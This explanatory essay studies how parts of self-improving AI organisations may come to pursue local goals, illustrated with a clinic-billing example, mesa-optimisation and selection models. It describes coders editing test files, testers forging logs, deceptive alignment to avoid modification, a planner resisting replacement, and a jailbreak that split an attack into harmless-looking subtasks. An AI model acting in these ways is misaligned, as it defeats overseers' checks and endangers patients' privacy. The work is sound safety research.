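# How sub-agents in a self-improving AI organisation can come to pursue goals of their own

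## AI organisations and how their parts are improved

An AI organisation is a group of AI agents, now usually language models, that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common aim. For example, one might write billing software for medical clinics. A planner reads a clinic's request and splits it into tickets, each a small job for one worker. Four coders pick up the tickets and write the code. A tester runs that code and reports what fails. All six can use a shared library of tools, which are short programs for recurring jobs such as reading a date or looking up a patient. The clinics need bills to be correct and patient records to stay private.

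The company that runs this organisation also keeps changing it. Every week a program tries out new versions of the planner's instructions, the coders' instructions, the tester and the tools, and the versions with the best results replace the old ones. After a year little of the original remains, and no person wrote most of the replacements. Each replacement beat its predecessor on some measurement, but that doesn't guarantee that the parts still work towards correct bills and private records. A coder might by then pursue a narrower goal, such as getting tickets closed, even when this leaves the clinic worse off. The question is whether and how the weekly replacements could cause this.

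### The organisation and its parts

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the term "AI organization" for systems of language models in which agents take on different roles, communicate with one another, and work towards a common goal. Requiring a common goal excludes systems whose agents compete for resources or play against each other. They use "agent" to mean a single language model whose prompt (the text of its instructions) sets its role. The same model can therefore fill every role in the organisation.

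The software team that Shen and colleagues built is close to the billing example. A project manager receives a requirements document, splits the work into pieces that can be done in parallel, and assigns these to coding agents as tickets. The coders write to a shared codebase and then ask another coder for approval, which that coder grants or refuses with comments. The finished product has only four to six core Python files. Unlike this team, the billing organisation has a separate tester and a library of tools that it keeps from one project to the next. It also changes from week to week, whereas Shen and colleagues held the underlying model fixed so that they could compare an organisation with a single agent. The organisations did better than the single agent on business goals but kept less closely to the developer's rules of conduct.

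A submodule is any replaceable part of such a system: a model, a prompt, a memory, a tool, a rule or a step in the workflow. A sub-agent is a submodule that chooses actions over several steps to complete a task that someone or something else has set it. The coders and the planner are sub-agents. The date-reading tool is only a submodule, because it takes in text and returns a date without choosing anything. The tester is a sub-agent if it is a language model that decides what to check, writes the checks and follows up odd results, but not if it is a fixed script that runs the same 50 checks every time. Sub-agents also contain submodules, so the weekly program can replace a whole coder or only its prompt.

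The score is the measurement that determines whether a part stays, spreads or changes. A coder's score might be the share of its tickets that pass the tester's checks. The organisation's aim is what its builders want the whole to achieve, including the limits they want it to stay within. In the example, the aim is correct bills and private records. The weekly program uses the score because it needs a number every Friday, and neither part of the aim can be measured directly by then. A leak of patient data, for instance, may come to light a year after the code that caused it.

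### The improvement loop

Suppose the coders' current prompt leads to code that passes the tester's checks on 70 out of 100 old tickets. To start a round of improvement, a language model writes four variants of the prompt. The program runs a coder with each variant on the same 100 tickets and counts the passes, which come to 64, 71, 69 and 77. It then copies the variant that scored 77 to all four coders. The next week, the model writes four variants of that prompt. They score 75, 78, 81 and 76, so the program gives the coders the one that scored 81, and the loop repeats.

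Nobody has to know why a wording works. That is much of the appeal, because the loop can find improvements that no engineer would have thought of. But it also leaves the number of passes as the only thing known about the winner, and that number depends partly on chance. If each of the 100 tickets independently has a 70% chance of passing, the number of passes varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.6, the square root of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3. If four new wordings were exactly as good as the old one, at least one of them would still score 77 or better in about 27% of rounds.

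There is a compact notation for all this. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a self-improving agent by its changeable components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{M},\ mem,\ \mathcal{T},\ \mathcal{W})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $mem$ the memory, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools and $\mathcal{W}$ the workflow, meaning the order in which things happen and who does them. The agent works on a task and leaves a record of the run, $\tau$, which lists the situations it met and the actions it took. Feedback $r$ then arrives, either from outside or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function $f$ turns the current components, the record and the feedback into new components:

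$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

Over a series of tasks, the updates form a chain, $\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$. The designer looks for an $f$ that maximises the total of $u(\tau_i, r_i)$ over all tasks, where $u$ is a utility that typically depends on how well the agent performed.

For one of the billing coders working on ticket 14, $\tau$ is the log of the files it opened and the code it wrote. Its $r$ is the tester's report, which shows that 18 of 20 checks passed and that both failures involved dates in the wrong format. A simple $f$ adds the note "check the date format first" to memory and leaves the model, tools and workflow unchanged. Only the record and the feedback enter $u$, and in practice $u$ may use only a little of those. If the coder copies patient names into a log file that no check covers, the run counts for as much as a clean one.

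The function $f$ can be almost anything, and the loop of variants and scores is one way to build it. For a given part, let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the current version and its variants, and let $s(v)$ be the score of version $v$. The new part is the $v$ with the highest $s(v)$. Other systems update without such a contest. Absolute-Zero, one of the methods that Shao and colleagues examined, has a single model alternate between setting and solving coding tasks, and trains it on the results. SE-Agent, a coding agent, condenses its past runs into strategies and carries these forward in memory. Other agents write tools during a task and store them for later tasks. AFlow is the closest to the billing company's weekly contest. It writes workflows as code and searches among them with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more trials on the branches that have done well so far. All four components can change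 for the worse in such systems. Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution".

Each of the six sub-agents in the example has its own $\theta$, but these bundles overlap. The four coders may run on the same model, and the shared library is part of every sub-agent's $\mathcal{T}$. A new version of the patient look-up tool therefore changes all six sub-agents at once, including those whose scores were not used to choose it.

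### One part, the whole, or the improver itself

The weekly program can score a part by itself or score the finished product. Suppose it is comparing two new wordings of the coders' prompt. When the coder is tested alone, wording A passes 80 of the 100 tickets and wording B passes 76. When each is used in the full organisation, with the planner, the tester and the library, the finished software meets 60 of 100 clinic requests with A and 66 with B, because B leads to plainer code that the other coders can build on with fewer mistakes. The program will therefore choose A if it scores the coder alone and B if it scores the finished software.

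Scoring the whole product takes far more work than scoring each part separately. With four kinds of part (planner, coder, tester, library) and five versions of each, testing the parts separately takes 20 trials. Testing every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, and each of those trials means building a complete product. Scoring the whole also gives only one number for all the parts together. If one combination meets 66 requests and another meets 60, the engineers can't tell from the scores which of the four parts made the difference. Designers therefore have good practical reasons to improve parts separately, even when they care only about the product.

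In both of those arrangements the engineers' program, which stands outside the organisation, carries out the improvement. Improvement becomes recursive when the improved system carries out the next round. Mere repetition isn't enough: fifty rounds under the same outside program are fifty rounds of ordinary improvement. But suppose the company gives the coders a new kind of ticket, "write a better prompt for the coders" or "speed up the program that compares variants". Now the product of one round does the work of the next. In the notation, the update function itself comes to depend on the current components, which one can write as

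$$\theta_{i+1} = f_{\theta_i}(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

The change marked by the subscript means that a flaw in a part can spread to the process that would otherwise have removed it. If the organisation rewrites its own tester and the new one misses a class of errors, the organisation will select every later coder using a tester that misses them.

In its looser sense, "recursive self-improvement" means that an improved AI system does part of the improving and people do the rest, which already happens. AI companies often use the term in a stricter sense. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes it as the point at which AI systems could independently contribute to creating more capable successors, and reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it has not reached that point.

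### Scale in 2026

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. (Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the sixth level no human takes part, and Anthropic reports no measured area of its research at that level.

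These are the company's own figures. It compiled the 26% from internal messages and documents, and Business Today notes that it concedes there is no standard method and that using AI systems to rate AI work carries a risk. People do supervise the work, but at this scale they have to do most of it through software. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. People still set much of the pace, though, since agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to another Anthropic study reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

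METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has made the only substantial outside assessment. It had access to internal data and staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers have little to check.

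On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule about using new models to build their successors. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter piece from techtrenches.dev, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to build the next one. The need for such a rule suggests that new models are ordinarily used this way at once. The same essay says that AI cannot yet build its own successor, and the newsletter objects that no outsider can verify the wait.

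These figures support the view that AI agents now do a large share of the work of improving AI, at a scale where people see only a small fraction of the individual actions. They don't show that the 30,000 agents form a single AI organisation. Shen and colleagues' conditions require roles, messages and a common goal, whereas these agents could be working separately, each for its own engineer.

### Where the question came from

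Before these systems existed, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) described the problem of "subsystem alignment" in *Embedded Agency*, which is how to build a unified agent whose subsystems don't fight against it or each other. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that would wreck the world to make more money. They added that such a sub-agent can also arise by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of possible parts may produce one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considered the effect of competition. In a scenario he labels speculative, companies give AI agents control over other AIs, agents with weaker constraints generally do better, and rivals copy the more capable designs. On this argument, a goal that people give to one AI may not survive among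 the agents it delegates work to.

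## What it means for a part to have its own goal

Suppose a coder in the billing organisation gets the ticket "correct the date on invoices". The weekly program keeps the coder's prompt if enough of its tickets pass the tester's checks. Over hundreds of tickets, the coder may do whatever makes the checks pass, even when the bill comes out wrong. Its language model may also contain a process that compares possible edits and picks the one with the best predicted test result. People use the word "goal" for the ticket's instruction, the program's selection rule, the coder's pattern of behaviour and the process inside the model, so the claim that the coder has a goal of its own can be true in one sense and false in another.

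| What "goal" can mean | In the coder's case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned subgoal | "Correct the date on invoices" | Read the ticket and the prompt |
| Score | Share of tickets that pass the tester's checks | Read the selection program and find the measurement that decides which version it keeps |
| Stable disposition | Getting checks to pass by whatever route is open | Block the usual route, or separate two outcomes that normally come together, and see which one the coder still brings about |
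| Represented objective | A criterion inside the model that ranks possible edits | Find the criterion, alter it, and see whether the coder's choices change to match |

A local goal is an outcome that a part reliably steers towards, even where doing so doesn't serve the organisation's aim. It is a disposition, and may or may not rest on an objective represented inside the model. An engineer can look up the part's assigned subgoal and its score, but has to run behavioural experiments to find a disposition. Finding a represented objective requires studying the model's internals, which is much harder.

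The distinction between a score and an objective inside the part comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through options for those that rank high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

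"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a system's "behavioural objective" as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Every object trivially has one by this definition. A bottle cap's objective, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap. Attributing a disposition to a coding sub-agent is useful to an engineer only if it predicts what the sub-agent will do in an untested situation.

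Such predictions are possible partly because some parts use information to reach an outcome. In an example from *Tackling the subagent problem*, a paperclip lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Someone who wants the paperclip must program a robot to fetch it, and will be asleep when the right door is announced. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds one time in 100, but one that uses the announcement can succeed every time, even though the person who programmed it never knew which door to choose.

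### A goal, a mistake or a missing instruction

Suppose a coder produces wrong bills on 20 of 200 tickets. It may have made ordinary slips, lacked a rule, or steered towards passing checks. The easiest experiment is to add the rule "the bill must be correct even if a check fails" and run the tickets again. If the wrong bills drop from 20 to 1, the coder lacked a rule.

If they don't drop, the direction of the errors is informative. Errors unrelated to the score should raise the number of passes about as often as they lower it, so the chance that 18 or more of 20 would raise it is about 1 in 5,000. But even that result wouldn't establish a goal. The weekly program discards prompts whose errors lower the score, so the errors that remain will tend to raise it even if each is only a habit and the coder isn't steering towards anything.

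Better evidence comes from situations that the selection never covered. Suppose the coder's usual trick is to write the expected total straight into the code. The engineer prepares 20 tickets on which this trick fails but an unfamiliar one would work, such as editing the file of checks. A coder with only the old habit would have no reason to edit the checks. If the coder edits them on 17 of the 20 tickets, despite the explicit rule about correct bills, and leaves them alone on similar tickets where the edit wouldn't produce a pass, that would be good evidence of a local goal, because it is reaching the same outcome by a new route. If the coder doesn't edit the checks, that is weaker evidence against a local goal, because it may have the goal but have failed to find the new route.

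Few existing tests work this way. *From personas to intentions*, a proposal for a science of AI motives, argues that most methods only describe behaviour on familiar kinds of input, while researchers need evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations of that behaviour. Without such evidence, training could improve a model's results on behavioural tests but leave its motives unchanged.

### Hard cases

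A thermostat is an awkward case for the definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the example of one that keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C. It steers towards that outcome, turning on the heating if someone opens a window in winter. It will also heat an empty building all weekend at the owner's expense, so it technically meets the definition of having a local goal. But it has only one way to reach its target temperature, and a person can change the target by turning a dial. Chin and colleagues say it doesn't set goals of its own. It seems best to treat local goals as a matter of degree, depending on how many different obstacles a part can get round, and to place the thermostat near the bottom of that scale.

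Engineers might score a tester by the number of builds it approves, to discourage needless rejections. After a few weeks, the winning version approves every build. The score explains how this behaviour arose, but the tester may be a single line of code that returns "pass", in which case it is like the bottle cap. The engineers could check whether it has a goal by accepting an approval only if it comes with the log of a clean test run. The one-line tester would get no more approvals through. A tester that forged the logs would have something much closer to a goal, and it would be a harder problem for the engineers because it might simply forge whatever they required next.

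A coder that breaks a privacy rule may have forgotten the rule rather than have a local goal. Suppose it writes patient names into a log file on 12 of 50 tickets, and the planner left the privacy rule out of those 12. If restating the rule stops the leaks, the coder lacked information. If names still appear on 11 tickets, and the log helped the code pass on all 11, a disposition towards passing explains the leaks better than forgetting does.

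The last case is a planner that stays in use although this harms the organisation. It writes plans in a shorthand that the coders' prompts have come to rely on. Every replacement planner does worse because the coders misread ordinary plans, so the weekly program keeps the old one even though it is slow and expensive. This could happen by accident, since planners with odd shorthands are hard to replace and so tend to remain. Similarly, a rule in the early program EURISKO gained a high rating by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

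To find out whether a part's behaviour is more than an accident, developers can test what it does when seeking reward conflicts with staying in place. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes an AI that seeks reward on its current task from an "influence-seeker", which does whatever keeps it in place, even if it gives up reward. Developers can separate the two with an "honest test", in which they offer high reward for behaviour that will count against deploying the AI. The company could offer the planner the top score for a key to the shorthand and announce that it will then replace the planner. A reward-seeker should hand over the key, while an influence-seeker should refuse, as should a planner that needs to survive for some further purpose. The test only works if the AI believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that it won't.

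### How a search can produce a part with an objective

Hubinger and colleagues call the process that searches for a good system the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses the base objective. In machine learning the base optimiser is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its results. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below". "Inner optimiser" is a plainer name. Its own criterion, the inner objective, is whatever happened to produce good results in training. They write the relationship in two lines:

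$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, meaning what it does in each situation. The network chooses the policy that does best on $O_{\text{inner}}$ (the paper's $O_{\text{mesa}}$). The base optimiser then chooses the network whose policy does best on $O_{\text{base}}$. The inner objective affects the base optimiser's choice only through the policy, so inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training score equally well on $O_{\text{base}}$.

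Their toy example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. If a new maze has blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors.

In practice the agreement needn't be perfect. Suppose one coder aims at correct bills and another at closed tickets, and their aims conflict on 2 of the 100 test tickets, where the tester catches the wrong bill. The coder that aims at correct bills passes 80 on average and the other passes 78. If their scores vary independently from run to run, each with a standard deviation of about 4, the coder that aims at closed tickets will still get the higher score in about a third of weekly contests.

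A coder's objective can therefore differ from the organisation's aim in two ways. The score may not match what the designers want, which is a failure of outer alignment, or the coder's objective may not match the score, which is a failure of inner alignment. A coder that aims at exactly its score has no inner misalignment, but it still has a local goal if closing tickets does not always lead to correct billing.

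Hubinger and colleagues classify how an objective can agree with the score for the wrong reason. In proxy alignment, the inner objective is a stand-in for the base objective. For example, a robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well in training, because a clean floor is a side effect of sweeping, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back and sweep again. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors to collect dust, but if it finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil instead.

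Approximate alignment arises when the network can't represent the base objective exactly and learns something close to it. In suboptimality alignment, the part behaves well because of some defect. For example, a coder that aims to have no failing checks may write good code as long as it hasn't discovered that it can delete the checks. A more capable model in the same role might soon discover this, so an upgrade that raises every score could also expose the wrong objective.

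In deceptive alignment, the part models the selection process and behaves well to avoid modification. In the paper's illustration, an agent has five episodes in a small grid. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across updates, some model of the selection pressure, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. The billing company's contest has no planned end, which makes that expectation less likely, though a part could also expect to find a way round the contest.

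### When inner optimisers are likely

Searching takes computation, and for some tasks it buys nothing. Simple rules play perfect tic-tac-toe. Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model of when it pays. Suppose a task comes in $N$ kinds, each of which needs a completely different response. The base optimiser has $P$ bits of search to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options. It can spend them on ready-made responses, but then the $N$ kinds must share them. Or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a part that does $x$ bits of searching for itself, afresh for each case. The total search behind each response is

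$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 kinds of task, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 102.5 bits, barely more than the 100 from ready-made responses alone. With 50 kinds, the best choice is $x = 25$, which gives 32.5 bits compared with 20. The more varied the work, the more a part gains from working out its own response.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists several other conditions that favour inner optimisers. A preference for compact solutions helps, because a rule for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. So do a large model, the ability to store intermediate results, and tasks that involve predicting people, since people often plan. A penalty on computing time works against inner optimisers, but it also makes any that do arise more likely to pursue crude proxies, which take less computation than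 relating each action to the real objective. The search must also be able to reach an inner optimiser through small improvements, but a partial planning algorithm may be useless.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that keeping each system's tasks narrow might make inner optimisers less likely. Giving the tester and coders separate jobs may not achieve this, because all six sub-agents may run on one language model, whose training covered far more than billing. If that model can already plan, the weekly contest doesn't have to create a search process. The contest rewrites only a page of instructions, but a new wording could be enough to direct the model's planning at the wrong outcome.

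All of this is theory, and Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments. They said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimisers. They also warned that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

### Which motivations survive selection

More recent work avoids that difficulty by considering only which motivations would lead to behaviour that selection keeps. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts with "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training credits it with good results. A "motivation" is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The term does not imply that any mechanism in the network is structured like a motive,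 so it refers to a disposition rather than a represented objective.

One can estimate how well a motivation would survive by diagramming what causes an AI to keep its influence and placing the motivation on the diagram. By this estimate, three kinds of motivation are most likely to survive. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or to get something closely tied to being selected, such as reward. Schemers seek selection as a means to something else, such as long-term power. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives and habits that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together.

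If the score has flaws, the list does not include what the designers intended. Suppose that 5 of a coder's 100 checks are wrong and pass only if the bill is incorrect.

| What the coder steers towards | Most checks it can pass | If a top score would lead to its replacement | Where it believes nobody will check for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bills and private records | 95 | Judges by the effect on clinics | Protects patient names |
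| A high score on this ticket | 100 | Takes the score | Has no reason to protect them |
| Staying in use | 100 | Gives up the score | Has no reason to protect them |
| A distant aim that requires staying in use | 100 | Usually gives up the score | Depends on the aim |
| Nothing in particular (habits) | 100 | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

The scores don't distinguish between the bottom four rows, and they penalise the coder the company wants. How much this matters depends on how much influence each motive has at the start. If patterns that aim at correct bills begin with 20 times the influence of patterns that aim at a high score, and each round multiplies influence in proportion to the checks passed, the advantage is gone after 59 rounds. With fewer rounds, the patterns that aim at correct bills would still have more influence.

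The 2025 account calls such starting advantages "implicit priors". A bias towards simplicity may favour a single motive that applies everywhere, while a bias towards speed may favour habits. A language model also has tendencies from its first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* uses this phase, whose text includes human dialogue and stories, to explain why AI assistants turn out human-like. Some of a coder's dispositions may therefore have formed before the organisation existed.

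Selecting against a motive can also replace it with a less visible one. Developers may notice a reward-seeker because it grabs reward openly. Redwood Research argues that if developers keep discarding such AIs, they may end up with influence-seekers, which have a reason to look well-behaved.

Present systems show some signs of this family of motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AIs routinely write expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It describes the pattern as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. That is an interpretation, and a bundle of habits could produce the same behaviour. The difference matters for how AIs behave later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) says that a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get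 reward when they became available, whereas an AI with a bundle of motives fitted to the training cases would be unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. It also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives, and that future motives may owe much to cultural change, in which one AI's ideas spread to others.

### The argument and its weak points

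The argument for local goals starts from the claim that a search for high-scoring parts will sometimes keep one that steers towards an outcome. But useful parts may instead be bundles of habits. Hubinger and colleagues accept this for much of the machine learning of their time, when developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. The usual reply is that habits fail in new situations, where a more general motive still leads to the high-scoring action and so gains influence. Yet *The behavioral selection model* itself calls it highly plausible that developers will use too few kinds of reward for this to matter much. A coder that works on date formats and invoice totals every week could do very well on habits alone, though the reply is stronger for a planner that gets a different request from every clinic.

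The next claim is that the goal belongs to a definite part. That part could be the coder's prompt, the prompt together with the model, or all four coders. A sub-agent in an organisation isn't necessarily an inner optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that their term refers to a whole network that searches, not to a smaller agent inside it. The part could even be a single action, as in the AIs Redwood Research considers, where each action is chosen for its own reward over that of later actions.

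In *Selection processes for subagents*, Kidd asks how sub-agents might form inside a network, other than by an inner optimiser creating them. An animal that may have to fight or flee immediately might benefit from preparing both responses in parallel. Training may find several short circuits, one per goal, more easily than one large circuit that serves every goal. Needs that vary independently, such as finding food and avoiding predators, might favour separate subsystems. Predicting a group of agents might require running internal models of them, and internal critics might improve performance. Kidd presents these as rough thoughts and doubts it is settled that even the human brain has sub-agents.

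The boundary of a part is easier to investigate in an AI organisation because engineers can swap the pieces. Suppose they test two prompts with each of two models. If prompt A leads to 18 edited check files in 20 tickets under either model, and prompt B leads to 1, then the disposition to edit check files comes from prompt A. If the edits appear only when prompt A is used with one particular model, the relevant part is the combination. Where to draw the boundary depends on what one wants to explain or replace, but some choices are still better than others.

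The argument also requires the part's outcome to differ from the organisation's aim, and one objection is that better tests could expose every difference. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the difficulty grows exponentially with the complexity of the objective. If an aim takes 10 bits to describe, about 1,000 shorter descriptions could compete with it, and at 30 bits about a billion could. But one well-chosen test can eliminate many rivals at once, so the number of tests need not grow nearly as fast. Someone still has to think of the situations in which the rivals would lead to different behaviour.

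Finally, a designer can directly set the goals of some parts but not others. Chin and colleagues explain why by distinguishing entities, which can set goals, from the systems they use to achieve them. The brakes in a delivery company's trucks are a subsystem with a fixed purpose. The drivers are sub-entities with goals of their own, which the company can't rewrite at will, so it influences them with rules and bonuses. An entity that runs all its own subsystems can easily set their goals, though choosing goals that work well together is harder. Chin and colleagues count an AI as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

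This suggests an experiment, though it doesn't settle which kind of part a coder is, since having its own goals is what would make it a sub-entity. The company can always set the assigned subgoal by rewriting the ticket and the prompt. If the coder's behaviour then changes to match, on both familiar and unfamiliar tickets, the company can treat it as a subsystem. If the coder keeps editing checks, the company has changed its instructions but not its disposition.

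The company could respond by taking away the coder's choices, for instance by letting it fill in only ten approved templates. Chin and colleagues observe that enforcing alignment this way typically reduces the range of situations a part can handle. A coder with ten templates has little room to pursue its own goals, but it also can't produce an eleventh kind of bill when a clinic asks for one.

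## How dividing a task can lose its purpose

A sub-agent can do harm without having a goal of its own. Suppose a clinic asks the billing organisation for software that posts reminders about unpaid bills, and says the reminders must not reveal a patient's treatment. The planner splits the request into four tickets, one of which reads "fill in the reminder from the invoice record". The invoice record includes the name of the treatment, so the coder puts it on the reminder. The coder would have left it out if the ticket had mentioned the rule, but the planner dropped the rule when it divided the work.

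### A sub-agent that cares only about stairs

Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem in section 5.2 of "Embedded Agency". An agent that builds houses may have to split up the job because it may have no other efficient way to find a solution. It might create a sub-agent to build the stairs. If that sub-agent cares about nothing else, it has no reason to leave room for a kitchen or to stop at the top floor. The house-builder needs a sub-agent that cares about stairs only in the context of houses.

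Giving each sub-agent the whole goal would save no work. A stair-builder that also had to weigh up the heating, the budget and the size of the bedrooms would be a second house-builder. So a subgoal has to be smaller than the whole goal but still refer to it.

In the billing organisation, such a pointer might be one more line on the ticket: "If this could reveal anything about a patient's health, stop and ask the planner." That is much shorter than the clinic's full requirements, and the coder doesn't need to know how the other three tickets work. But the coder must still recognise a health detail, and the planner must have the rule to answer. "Make sure the tester approves" is even shorter, but it points the coder to the tester instead of the clinic.

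Demski and Garrabrant also ask how to get a subsystem to do X rather than convince the wider system that it is doing X. Suppose one coder checks 50 reminders for health details and reports that all 50 are clean, while another checks none and sends the same report. If the planner sees only the reports, it will treat the two coders identically. The planner could recheck all the reminders, but then it would be doing the work it delegated. Checking a random 5 would be less work, but if 2 of the 50 contain a health detail, the planner would miss both about 81% of the time.

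Garrabrant gave an extreme case in the discussion under *Subsystem Alignment* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), the online version of this part of the paper. A very capable subsystem whose job is to keep an accurate map of the world for the rest of the agent could falsify the map slightly, so that the parts relying on it gave the subsystem more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable and so easier to map. Garrabrant thought this unrealistic because he expected a real system to go off in some random direction long before it pursued its assigned job so thoroughly.

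In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether subgoals have to cause such trouble. He thought the argument seemed to assume that sub-agents have long-term goals. When he writes a post, he just aims to write a good post and rarely thinks about his wider goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word to make it as informative as possible. A subgoal could come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only normal strategies.

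A commenter called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models, described one that can only choose which items from a list to show a user. He argued that little could go wrong even if a superhuman AI took its place, as long as the AI could do nothing else. David Manheim replied that the problem doesn't depend on how clever the subsystem is. If a designer can't pass on the full objective, even a simple subsystem may lack the information it needs to do what the designer wants.

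These arguments concern two different failures. Shah's limits would probably stop a stair-builder from taking over the kitchen, but they wouldn't have kept the treatment off the reminder, because the coder stayed within its job and made an ordinary edit in a few minutes. Restricting the coder's output would have helped only if somebody had remembered to exclude the treatment field, and that person could just as easily have put the rule on the ticket.

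Demski and Garrabrant suspect that subgoals that people or an AI set explicitly may be the easier case, since whoever sets them can learn to delegate well. They worry more about problems that nobody knows how to divide any further. For these, designers have to find parts by trial and error, and some of those parts may be inner optimisers.

### A goal may not be the sum of its pieces

Hendrycks gives two reasons why an AI that delegates its goal to other AIs may fail to achieve it. Breaking a goal down can distort it, because the goal may not be the sum of its pieces. The delegates may also have goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or gaining influence. He presents the two reasons together, but they need different evidence, because dividing a goal could distort it even if every delegate did exactly as told.

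For example, suppose a clinic with 20,000 patients wants two reports, and the planner gives each coder the same privacy rule that no entry may narrow a patient down to fewer than 50 people. One coder lists each invoice number with the patient's postcode, which is shared by 200 patients on average. The other lists it with the day and month of the patient's birth, which are shared by about 55. Both reports follow the rule, but anyone who has both can match the invoice numbers to link a patient's postcode and birthday. In a postcode with 200 patients, that identifies a single patient in about 58% of cases.

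Dividing a task also harms its limits more than its output. Suppose the planner copies the privacy rule correctly onto 98% of tickets. In a project with 40 tickets, an average of about 39 will include the rule. If the rule concerned something that adds up, such as speed, the clinic would hardly notice that one ticket lacked it. But a single leak can break a promise of privacy, and the chance that at least one of the 40 tickets lacks the rule is about 55%. An organisation that divides its work could therefore get more done and still break more rules, even if none of its agents change what they are trying to do.

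People have already exploited this. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude during an espionage campaign. The group used Claude to split the attack into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude sub-agents carry them out. The harm was visible only in the whole attack, and each sub-agent could judge only its own subtask.

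Even agents that share a goal may not achieve it together. Hendrycks cites the economist Thomas Schelling, whose model of housing showed that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity. So giving each coder the full text of the organisation's aim would solve the problem of the missing rule, but not necessarily that of the two reports, where each coder also needs to know what the other is doing.

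All this makes Hendrycks's claim easy to accept, partly because the claim is only that a goal *may* not be the sum of its pieces. How often that matters depends on the goal and on whether anyone checks the finished product. For example, a reviewer who tried to identify patients from both reports would find the leak in an afternoon.

### Delegates with goals of their own

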